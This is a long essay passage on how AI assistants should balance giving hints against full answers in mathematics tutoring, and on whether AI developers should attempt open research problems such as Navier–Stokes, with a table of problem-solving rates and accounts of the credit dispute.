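The decision is harder if the person said on Monday, "Only hints, even if I beg," and begs on Thursday night. The assistant should remind them of Monday's request and ask whether they want to set it aside. They predicted this message and asked the assistant not to give in, and they can tell whether they are having a moment of weakness or have sensibly changed their mind, while the assistant can't. If they want to set the request aside, the assistant should give the answer. In the model above, the reminder is worth its penalty of 0.5 if there is still a 30 percent chance that they would rather finish alone. If that chance drops to 3 percent once they confirm, answering has an expected penalty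 of only 0.3, and asking again would be nagging.

The strongest case for refusing is a commitment with an end date, such as "Don't tell me before Saturday, whatever I say." The person has anticipated asking sooner and limited the wait to a few days. The assistant can reasonably refuse until Saturday, unless something has changed that the person did not foresee, such as a friend urgently needing the result. A refusal is unlikely to stop a determined person, who can paste the puzzle into another assistant. The commitment therefore works mainly as a reminder, which may be enough for someone tempted late at night.

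### Teachers and examiners

People other than the person asking may also have an interest in the answer. A lecturer wants students to learn from an exercise, while a student may only want the credit. The lecturer might offer a weak version of the Ulysses argument, that students agreed to do the exercises when they enrolled, so an assistant that refuses to solve them is only holding them to a commitment. But few students enroll hoping that someone will refuse to help them, and many enroll mainly for the degree.

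It is better for the lecturer to choose the tool. If a school gives its students a tutor instructed to give only hints, the tutor doesn't have to guess whether someone wants the answer or the work, and students can see which rules apply. The lecturer can use an ordinary assistant to write the solution sheet. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that educators are among those who have raised alarms about chatbots and cheating. A hints-only tutor protects the exercises students do with it, but a student who wants to cheat will use something else.

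Examiners want to know what a student can do alone, and other people rely on the grades they give. Cheating therefore harms employers and students who did their own work, and in some professions patients or clients. An assistant that refuses to help someone cheat is protecting these people, so the refusal isn't paternalistic, and it makes little difference whether the cheat would rather have done the work.

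Adding one more term to the model accounts for this. Let q be the chance that the question comes from an examination in progress, and E the harm to others if the assistant answers it. The expected loss from answering is then pS + qE. If p is 0.02, q is 0.1 and E is 30, that loss is 3.2, compared with 1.96 for withholding when W is 2, so the assistant should hold back where it would otherwise have answered. Asking the user doesn't help much, because someone who is cheating has a reason to lie.

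But E should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If nine out of ten cheats would get the answer from another assistant, E falls to 3 and the expected harm of answering falls to 0.5, so the assistant should answer. Refusals also hurt honest students who practice on last year's paper, which looks much like this year's. No assistant can reliably tell from the text of a question whether the person asking is taking an exam, so an examiner who needs to know what students can do alone should supervise the exam.

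## Giving help that leaves the solution to the person

An assistant can still do a lot for someone who wants to solve a problem themselves. It has to say enough to get them unstuck but leave them the part they wanted to do. Human tutors faced this difficulty long before AI companies did, and the companies have borrowed many of their methods.

### Scaffolding and Pólya's questions

Psychologists call this kind of help scaffolding, because the tutor removes it as the learner needs it less. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term to describe how a tutor taught thirty children, aged three to five, to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone. If a child got stuck, the tutor tried explaining first and put blocks together herself only when that failed.

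The tutor's rule was to give more help after a failure and less after a success. If she told a child which block to use and the child picked the wrong one, she would point at the right one. If the child then fitted it, she would go back to a general question such as "What comes next?" Each attempt showed her how much the child could do, so she didn't have to judge this in advance.

Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the 1976 paper was descriptive, although teachers often treat it as experimental proof. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton compared the rule with other ways of teaching, and the children taught by the rule could do the most on their own afterward. But a small experiment with preschoolers and wooden blocks is only weak evidence about adults and theorems.

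Children seem to want to help from an early age, though helping only as much as necessary is harder. In *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children*, Wood (2021) describes toddlers who had learned to get a cookie out of a transparent tube, and says that children of that age spontaneously help each other.

The mathematician George Pólya wrote *How to Solve It* (1945) partly for teachers who wanted to help students without solving problems for them. He thought a teacher should leave the student "a reasonable share of the work", and he listed questions that suit almost any problem, such as "What is the unknown?", "Do you know a related problem?", "Could you solve part of it?" and "Can you check the result?" These questions don't reveal the solution, and students can learn to ask them without a teacher.

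Pólya also explained why a hint can be too specific. In his example, a student has to find the diagonal of a box from its length, width and height, and the teacher suggests using Pythagoras's theorem. A student who is already close hardly needs the hint, and one who isn't may not see its point. If the hint works, it gives away nearly the whole solution. It also doesn't help with the next problem, because the student has no idea how the teacher thought of it.

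People can answer all of Pólya's general questions and still be stuck. A tutor therefore needs some hints between those questions and the full solution, and a hint ladder orders them by how much they give away, starting with the least.

### A hint ladder for one theorem

Suppose an amateur wants to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². The amateur has asked for hints and hasn't made any progress yet.

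| Rung | What the assistant says | What is left for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | What is the nth odd number? Write out the claim with it. | The formula 2n − 1, an idea for the proof, and the proof |
| 2. Try small cases | Work out the sum for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. | Noticing how the sums grow, and a reason that covers every n |
| 3. Ask for the pattern | How much do you add to get from each square to the next? | Seeing that the increase is always the next odd number, and showing why |
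| 4. Suggest the borders | Draw a square of dots and put an L-shaped border along two sides to make the next square. How many dots did you add? | Counting the border and drawing the conclusion |
| 5. Give the proof | The full argument | Checking it, understanding it and using it elsewhere |

The proof on the last rung starts with a single dot. To turn a square with k dots on each side into the next larger one, we add k dots along the top, k down one side and one in the corner, which makes 2k + 1. The borders therefore contain 3, 5, 7 dots and so on. After n − 1 borders, the square has n dots on each side, so the first n odd numbers add up to n².

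Some rungs give away more than others. Restating the claim and trying small cases is sensible advice for almost any statement about whole numbers, so the amateur loses very little by hearing it. The small cases don't prove anything, as the amateur who tested n² + n + 41 would have found out at n = 40. From the third rung, the amateur learns where to look. Someone comfortable with algebra can finish from there without any picture, because (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1. The fourth rung gives away the main idea of the picture proof, leaving mostly counting.

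An assistant that follows the tutor's rule doesn't automatically move up the ladder. Suppose the amateur reaches the fourth rung and counts 2k + 2 dots in the border because they counted the corner twice. The assistant can ask how many dots it takes to turn a two-by-two square into a three-by-three one. The amateur counts five, finds the mistake, and needs no more help for now, so the assistant should say nothing about how to finish.

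The ladder also depends on what the solver has tried. Another amateur may have written the sum forward and, underneath, the same sum backward, but not yet added the columns. Each column adds up to 2n and there are n columns, so twice the sum is 2n², which completes the proof. A hint about L-shaped borders would lead this amateur away from a nearly finished proof, so it is much better to ask what the columns add up to.

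Even someone who needed the fifth rung can still apply the idea themselves. The assistant might ask them for a quick way to add 7 + 9 + 11 + 13. The picture is a seven-by-seven square of dots with a three-by-three corner missing, so the answer is 49 − 9 = 40.

### Study modes in current products

Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) notes that OpenAI's team admits people can use standard ChatGPT as an "answer machine". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer a mode that guides people toward an answer. Most users can turn it on and off.

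OpenAI's study mode, launched in July 2025, asks students questions, offers hints and checks their understanding. *Introducing study mode* (2025) says that it uses the same underlying model as the rest of ChatGPT, with instructions OpenAI wrote with teachers and scientists. OpenAI could revise these instructions quickly, in exchange for accepting "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes", and planned to train the behavior into its main models later. If a student demands the answer, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But the student can switch the mode off mid-conversation and ask again.

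Some students have less control over whether they use study mode. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that parents can schedule "Study hours", when a teenager's new conversations start in study mode. Institutions with ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, can require the mode, and the switch then disappears. Study hours don't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager may be able to continue an earlier one without study mode. Neither setting covers Projects, which are folders of related chats.

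Google's version, Guided Learning, arrived in Gemini a week after study mode. Google's Maureen Heymans was less optimistic than OpenAI about relying on instructions, writing in *Guided Learning in Gemini* (2025) that improving the prompts "wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool". So Google trained LearnLM, a family of models tuned for teaching, and built its abilities into Gemini. Google also instructs the model to guide users to a homework answer instead of providing it, according to Meares (2025) in *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*. Users select the mode before sending a question, using what Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes as a toggle in the prompt box.

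Anthropic first offered Claude's learning mode only to universities. When it opened the mode to everyone, users could pick it from a menu and turn it off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. The mode now takes slightly more effort to find. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that Learning has become a skill, an add-on that users install from a directory and then activate in a conversation. Users can instead write what they want into their general instructions, which apply to every conversation.

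These modes are hard to criticize as paternalistic, at least for adults, who have chosen the hints and can turn them off. But because the modes are optional, they do little for someone who never thinks to turn them on, or who turns them off as soon as a problem gets difficult.

### Training and testing a tutor

Developers mostly train assistants to answer questions, so an instruction to hold back works against much of that training. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tutor instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

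The tutor, a small language model with seven billion parameters, discussed math problems with a second model that played the student. After each conversation, the student model attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's score was the share of correct attempts. Other models checked the teaching, including whether the tutor had given the answer away, and the tutor lost points if it failed their checks.

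The size of that penalty can determine which kind of tutoring scores higher. Suppose students succeed 90 percent of the time when a tutor reveals the answer and 50 percent of the time when it gives only hints. Without a penalty, revealing the answer scores 0.9 and hinting scores 0.5. With a penalty of 0.75, revealing the answer scores only 0.15. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried a range of penalties and measured how much the student's success rate rose and how often the tutor leaked the solution. They found that larger gains in student success came with more leaks, so a developer has to decide how many leaks to accept. Their tutor performed about as well as the much larger LearnLM. It also kept more of its own ability to solve problems than models trained to copy examples of good tutoring.

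But a simulated student never gets bored or wants to go out. Solving a problem right after discussing it is also poor evidence of learning, as the experiments on rereading and recall showed with people.

TutorBench, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Scale AI, tests tutoring without live students. It contains 1,490 expert-written cases based on high school and Advanced Placement courses. In each case, a model has to explain something to a confused student, give feedback on a student's work, or offer a hint that keeps the student working. Another model grades the reply against criteria written for that case. None of the 16 leading models tested scored above 56 percent. Claude models were the best at encouraging students to do the work and weaker at the other two tasks.

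Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The result is still interesting because the best models of 2025 were already very good at school mathematics. *MathTutorBench* (2025), by Jakub Macina and colleagues, also found that a model that can solve problems is not necessarily good at teaching. Neither benchmark measures whether students learn.

Better evidence comes from a randomized trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a company that runs a math-learning platform, ran in 2025 with 165 students at British secondary schools. Some of the students got help written by LearnLM. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before sending it and approved 76 percent with few or no changes. Afterward, the students who got LearnLM's messages solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for students whose tutors wrote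 their own messages. The difference is small, and the trial was exploratory. Tutors also supervised the model closely, while a student using Guided Learning alone has no such supervision.

OpenAI has published less about its own product. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens, it wrote that its early evaluation of tools like study mode had shown "promising gains in student performance", but gave no figures.

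### How hints go wrong

People can treat a hint ladder as a slow way to get the answer. In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that students who asked for help in their geometry program usually clicked through to the last hint, which practically stated the answer. In a chat, people do this by repeatedly asking for another hint without making an attempt in between. Ryan Baker and colleagues called such behavior "gaming the system" in 2004, and found that it was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other kind of off-task behavior. This is only a correlation, and students who can't do an exercise have more reason to game the system.

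An assistant can ask for an attempt before it gives the next hint, though a student can type something meaningless. Skipping to the last hint isn't always misuse. Benjamin Shih and colleagues found in 2008 that some students used the last hint as a worked example, and that those who spent time thinking about it tended to learn more. A beginner who skips to the proof about odd numbers, studies it, and then uses the picture to add 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 has used the hints well.

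A hint can also reveal the main idea by accident. The sign is that a solver who had been stuck for days finishes within a minute, using only routine steps. Models are prone to this because a hint that leads straight to the answer looks good when judged by whether the person then succeeds. The assistant can reduce the risk by working out the solution first, identifying the hardest step to think of, and leaving it out of the early hints. If it can see two proofs, it should avoid hinting at the one the solver isn't looking for.

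Experts have the opposite complaint. A number theorist who asks whether a lemma is standard doesn't want to be asked what they already know about primes. You can usually recognize the problem when the person's replies get shorter or repeat information from their original message. *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026) describes how Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal, asked ChatGPT for Teens to write a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*, and it prompted her to think about the characters instead. She approved because she was judging it as a tool for students, but a teacher who needed the guide for the next morning would have been annoyed. OpenAI advises users who find study mode too basic to say so and ask for harder questions, though a good tutor would notice without being told.

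Models also give away solutions under pressure. For example, a student writes "I still don't get it" three times, and the model then gives the whole solution, though the student never asked for it and probably needed a different hint. If the student had changed their mind and asked for the solution, the assistant should normally give it. Giving the solution is clearly a failure when a school has set the tutor to give only hints.

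Study mode can stop working as intended even if nobody pushes it for an answer. Annie, an eleventh-grader who reviewed it for Weldon's article, said ChatGPT seemed to forget how she had asked it to teach as a conversation got longer. *MathTutorBench* likewise found that tutoring becomes harder for models in longer dialogues. OpenAI's help page says study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and suggests that users ask for hints again. That works for someone who wants to solve the problem alone, unless the reply has already given away the solution.

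A confident wrong hint may do more damage than a wrong answer, because it is harder to check. Suppose the assistant tells the amateur that the borders, counting the first dot as a border, have 3, 5, 7 dots and so on. The total for n borders is then n² + 2n, and the amateur may spend an evening looking for a mistake in their own algebra. Testing n = 1 would expose the error, since the formula gives three dots where there is only one. Vaguer advice, such as a suggestion to use a method that can't work, may give the amateur nothing to test.

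Such errors used to be common. When ChatGPT wrote the math help for the experiment with 274 people, it failed quality checks on 32 percent of the problems. The researchers then had it solve each problem several times and kept the most frequent answer, which cut the failures to almost none in algebra and 13 percent in statistics. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial had the correct solutions in its instructions. Current models make far fewer mistakes on school problems. They can still mark a student's unusual but correct attempt as wrong, and a student who has just started to doubt the attempt is likely to believe them.

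### Do people choose these modes?

Many people use assistants to learn. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, which found that about one in ten ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 involved tutoring. That would be around 250 million messages a day. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That category is broad enough to include a teenager who pastes in an essay question and copies the reply. Neither figure measures how many people turned on study mode.

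Other evidence suggests that many students don't look for guidance. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on 574,740 conversations that university students had with Claude before the company opened learning mode to everyone. In about 47 percent of them, the students wanted an answer or a finished text with little discussion. Some of these students may have been checking work they had already done, or asking about things they didn't want to learn. In Tennessee, where Khanmigo always gave hints and students couldn't choose another mode, the median student rarely wrote to it even after making a mistake.

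Teachers may have more influence than the design of the switch. Medzerian (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*, reports on a University of Southern California study that found students mostly take shortcuts with chatbots unless their professors teach them to use the tools more carefully. Google has made a link to Guided Learning that teachers can post in their online classrooms, so students start in that mode without looking for it.

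## Deciding whether AI should attempt an open research problem

A hint ladder protects only people who ask an assistant for hints. If an AI developer uses its own system to attempt a mathematician's conjecture, the ladder doesn't help the mathematician, who never asked that system anything. The developer, and anyone else who can afford to run a strong model on the problem, has to decide whether to attempt it at all.

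### Tao's argument that good problems are scarce

On September 8, 2026, Tao (2026) warned that AI is using up good open problems like a mineral that does not renew itself. He spread the argument over several posts, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good open problem is valuable mainly because work on it produces ideas.
2. Good problems are scarce.
3. AI solves good problems faster than mathematicians identify new ones.
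4. So good problems will run out, and mathematics will lose its main means of progress.

Useful problems are scarce, even though anyone can invent as many problems as they like. Tao compares this to a country that is short of drinking water although an ocean surrounds it. Most possible problems either lead nowhere, like finding a distant digit of pi, or are so easy or so far beyond known techniques that nobody would learn anything from trying them. Left to Solve, a website where people can set their own AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, but we can learn little from that count about how many are worth a year of someone's time.

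Tao also thinks AI makes replacement problems harder to find. Mathematicians used to look for problems slightly beyond the reach of current methods, which required a sense of how hard problems were. In many areas that sense no longer helps, because it doesn't predict which problems AI will solve. A promising problem is therefore precious. Tao saw a danger that rumors would set off an AI effort to finish someone's problem first, and that danger had just become real.

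### The Navier–Stokes episode

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians did not know whether a well-behaved flow could develop a singularity, a point where an infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, a flow without an outside force never breaks down, and in the other two, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

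Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns in fluid equations with an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took up this work with a lot of help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes the project as a purely personal collaboration. On August 15 they obtained a breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. They verified the proof in Lean a week later and began rewriting it so that people could read it.

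OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It then set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model working in coordinated groups, found a Navier–Stokes proof within 88 hours of the first agents starting. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars." OpenAI announced the proof on September 8, about twelve hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result.

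The two sides tell the rest differently.

| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| How much did people guide the model? | OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During a call he learned that a whole team had worked on it and had also tried easier problems. | Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, added easier problems, and passed useful ideas between groups. |
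| Why did it solve the version with an outside force? | He knew of almost nobody else working on that version, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI had solved it. | Its agents tried all the versions. Its own Euler result has no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's. |
| Did their unpublished work help? | They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer. | Neither the researchers nor the agents saw the work before its release. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. |
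| What did OpenAI offer? | OpenAI would publish a day after they did, or he would write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge. He declined both offers. | A joint announcement recognizing their priority, because it believed from the rumor that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. |

Buckmaster stressed that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it drew on their data, and was not accusing anyone. The accounts now largely agree about human guidance, and the remaining complaint is about what OpenAI told him at first. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also described the proof as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Outsiders can't determine whether the proof drew on the data, because they can't inspect what OpenAI trained its models on.

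Even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point, the episode supports Tao's claim about rumors, since OpenAI says a rumor started its effort. Readers were also worse off, because Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but he and Alpöge published in a hurry. He apologized for an Euler paper that he called "AI slop."

This case is a poor example of AI taking a problem away from people who were managing without it, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI to complete Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's program. A rule that AI must leave alone whatever people are working on would have stopped Buckmaster as well as OpenAI, even though he gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa full credit for the basic idea. After OpenAI's announcement, Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock."

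The proof also doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

### What the Fields medallists asked for

Tao published the declaration by 25 Fields medallists three days after OpenAI's announcement. He had been optimistic about AI for years, and Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

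The signatories object to companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks of how capable their models are. They write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods, write them up properly or cite the people whose work they build on. They fear that mass-producing verdicts of "true" or "false" could destroy "fertile ground", a concern close to Tao's worry about scarce problems. They also think that an idea conceived by AI becomes "fully alive" only when willing mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject.

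The declaration does not ask for a ban or a pause, or name any problem that AI should leave alone. It says that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical understanding, and it calls on mathematicians, AI companies and society to deal with the conflict urgently. It is therefore weak support for abstaining. Someone could sign it and still believe OpenAI was right to attempt Navier–Stokes, provided it then spent six months on a readable proof with proper credit. Other mathematicians have proposed rules and boycotts.

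### Can people learn from a problem that AI has solved?

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász doubts that his colleagues always cared so much about ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he points out that journals and prize committees have long given their highest rewards for solving old, famous problems, and that people have started calling these problems mere proxies for developing theories now that AI can solve them. This seems a fair description of how the profession behaved, but Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding more than answers, so the view did not originate as a response to AI.

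A bigger weakness in Tao's argument is that a problem can be valuable for the ideas it leads to, even if a machine produces them. *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) reports that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas that go far beyond quickly carrying out arguments a strong researcher would already understand.

OpenAI's release of October 6 gave mathematicians many more examples to judge. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, whose favorite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart." The solutions show how much the model relies on human work, but Sauer also learned from them that the trick is more powerful than its inventor had realized.

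The same release contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz had been working toward a proof for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, quotes her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but said it introduced "a completely new bizarre code" and thought there was a lot to learn from it.

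Goldberg (2026) describes a solution that offers much less in *Mathematics and AI*. The Jacobian conjecture, about when a transformation made of polynomials can be undone, had been open since 1884. In July 2026, AI disproved it with a counterexample a few lines long. Anyone can check it, but Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, says it doesn't really teach us anything. This case was unusual, though. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only 21 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples.

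Readers would have learned no more from the same few lines if a person had found them. But people usually spend years failing first, and along the way they prove lemmas, invent methods and explain them to students. AI systems fail too, and their failures might be just as instructive, but most are never published. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, but Leech and colleagues found that it summarized the model's attempts at only ten. So Tao's first premise is stronger as a criticism of what companies publish than as a reason for AI to stay away from problems.

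### How fast are good problems disappearing?

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) provides the best evidence on how quickly open mathematical problems are being solved. Binder ranked the problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. People and AI systems have solved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

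| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Share solved per year | Solved since May 2026 | Share solved per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved 177 of these problems, or about 3.5 a year. If they identified new ones of similar quality equally fast, the supply of open problems held steady. At the recent pace, about 60 percent of open problems are solved each year, so keeping 300 open would take 180 new ones a year. If mathematicians still found only 3.5 a year, the supply would shrink to about six, where the number solved each year would roughly match the number found.

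But Binder counted solutions, and nobody has counted how many good problems mathematicians identify. The ranking can't provide that count. An excellent problem posed last month has hardly any mentions yet and may take years to reach the top 300. When a problem on the list is solved, another moves up, so there will always be a top 100 whether or not the new entries are good. Frequent mentions are also only a rough sign that a problem produces ideas, since people may keep mentioning a problem because it is famous.

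AI may not keep solving open problems at its current pace, because it solves the problems that suit it first and those that remain may be harder for it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model got results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried and fully solved 63 percent of those 372, or about 6 percent of all it tried. But new models arrive every few months, and trying again is cheap enough that a developer has little financial reason to be selective. Binder estimates that a typical solution costs about $110 in computing, although Navier–Stokes cost about $2.7 million.

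Juhász thinks that most solved problems lead to new ones, so mathematics will go on as before, only faster. The disagreement depends mainly on whether this is true. If each solution led to at least one new problem of the same quality, the supply of problems would not run out, however quickly AI worked. It could still run low for a while, because people often have to understand a solution before they see what to ask next, and they have understood few of the recent ones.

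Solving a field's main problems can slow research in it. Binder gives the example of invariant theory, a branch of algebra that went quiet after David Hilbert solved its most interesting problems around 1890. But Hilbert's methods became part of the foundation of modern algebra, and mathematicians revived invariant theory in the 1960s. Mathematics would have been worse off if he had left the problems alone to keep the field active.

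Mathematicians can also find new problems by being more ambitious. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, hopes that AI will help people derive more of physics rigorously. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma spent years on the intricate work of deriving the equation for a thin gas from the motion of colliding balls. Doing the same by hand for other physical theories would be too difficult. Binder's count is good evidence that AI is using up well-known problems extraordinarily fast, but we don't yet know whether mathematics will run out of good ones.

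### Problems for training young researchers

Goldberg's argument concerns the more modest problems that doctoral students train on. Universities also judge them by the open problems they have solved, and she writes that next month's model can probably do in minutes what would take a student four years. Problems too deep for AI can't replace these, because they are likely to take decades.

She has tenure and says people in her position can keep trying to understand things. But many young people are leaving mathematics, and she fears a shortage of mathematicians later. She expects AI-generated solutions to dominate for about 20 years, after which the world will need people to introduce the key ideas for further progress. Those people would have to start training now. The Fields medallists similarly count students among their profession's most precious resources. The day after the Navier–Stokes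 announcement, a student came to Ranade's office hours and asked to talk about it because "I really need some therapy."

The prediction about the next 20 years is the weakest part of Goldberg's argument. She doubts that AI will ever produce the key ideas, while Sahai thinks it is already producing beautiful ones. Her second reason doesn't depend on the prediction. She argues that the purpose of research is human understanding, so some people must have the skills to understand it.

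A student can learn a lot from a problem that somebody has already solved, but can't present the solution as a new result in a thesis or job application. Universities could instead give credit for explaining an AI proof, simplifying it or finding out why it works. Goldberg also thinks mathematicians must provide the solution, so her argument supports changing how they judge one another at least as much as it supports keeping AI away from problems.

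Such a change would come too late for someone in the third year of a doctorate. Developers could help these students by leaving typical thesis problems alone for a few years, but a rival, a hobbyist or a student's own supervisor could still solve one with a publicly available model. Goldberg has seen such models solve difficult problems from a single prompt, including some that she had failed to solve.

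### The comparison with a cure for cancer

Juhász imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value running experiments and the understanding they gain from them. Almost everyone would find their refusal outrageous. He poses a dilemma for mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems. If the answers have value to the public, excluding AI sacrifices a public benefit, but if they have none, it is hard to explain why the public should pay people to look for them.

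He also compares these mathematicians to a coachman who sees the first cars and protests that the real goal of travel is the journey. Aaronson similarly criticizes people who don't want AI to spoil their fun. He calls their position "totally untenable" because they haven't explained why restricting AI would serve the public, anyone is free to solve a mathematical problem, and nobody could enforce the restriction.

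This reply is convincing against anyone who only wants to protect mathematicians' enjoyment or careers, but less so against Tao and Goldberg, who are also concerned with the public interest. They believe that taking the answers now will later leave society with fewer ideas, or fewer people able to use them. A rebuttal has to show that this is unlikely or that the answers are worth that loss.

Answers about cancer would clearly be worth it. The disease kills about ten million people a year, so even a month's delay would be terrible. By contrast, Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly to split signals into frequencies. The old method takes about n log n steps for n data points. The new one raises the logarithm to a power of roughly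 0.9999999999999. For a trillion data points, that would save less than one step in a trillion, even ignoring any extra overhead.

Pure mathematics does become useful, though often only after a long time, and both Juhász and Goldberg stress that nobody can predict which parts will. RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. If Euler had needed two more years, people would almost certainly still have had RSA by 1977, since nobody had much use for it before computers. Delaying one theorem with no known use therefore does very little harm on average, but delaying all such theorems for 20 years could be quite harmful, because some would turn out to matter and others would have led to theorems that matter.

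A medicine also differs from a proof in that it can work without anyone understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable in mathematics, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. Aaronson likewise expects practical benefits from the October results if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them. Juhász partly allows for this, since he has in mind proofs that people can read.

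Cohn's claim has exceptions, and the medical comparison works best for these. If a proof shows that an encryption scheme is unsafe, its users should switch to another one whether or not they can follow the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is a milder case. Buckmaster points out that certifying it would make thousands of theorems that assume it unconditional. No one would need to understand the proof for this, although he adds that no one doubted the hypothesis anyway.

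### When the case for abstaining is strong or weak

Urgency and known applications weigh heavily against leaving a problem to humans. If someone is waiting for the answer and could use it immediately, a developer should usually attempt the problem, even if this ruins a student's thesis. The student's loss is real, but others can compensate for it, for example by giving the student more time and a new topic.

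The developer's purpose also matters. OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on the progress of its models. Engineers already use the equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather, and they could continue to do so without the proof. A company that mainly wants to demonstrate what its model can do has less reason to choose a problem that other people are about to solve. It could pick one that nobody is working on, though solving it would attract much less attention.

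The case for waiting is stronger when people are already working on the problem, particularly if they need time to develop a method that could be useful elsewhere. Researchers could be scooped before AI, and Juhász has always thought twice before discussing his ideas, but a human rival who hears a rumor usually needs months to catch up, and OpenAI needed about four days. The case for waiting weakens once a group has had a reasonable chance to finish, because it would be wrong to let anyone reserve a famous problem for life by claiming to be working on it.

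A problem's usefulness for training students is a reason for AI to leave it alone only if the student needs it to be unsolved. For example, a student two years into a thesis on a problem needs it to stay unsolved, while a lecturer who wants good practice problems for next year's class can use theorems that have already been proved.

For Navier–Stokes, these considerations favor a short wait. Nobody needed the answer that week, and a few more months would have given Buckmaster and Alpöge time to write a paper they weren't ashamed of. The considerations don't favor AI staying away from the problem permanently, since the pair were using AI themselves and probably would have gone on to attempt the full problem.

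However, a developer can wait only for people it knows about. On September 3, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he had results coming. He recalls that the mathematician replied the same day, asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. Buckmaster put off the conversation until the following week. That was understandable given the rumors, because naming his problem would also have shown OpenAI which one to solve. OpenAI's agents found their proof two days later.

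## Checking what people can still do after AI has solved a problem

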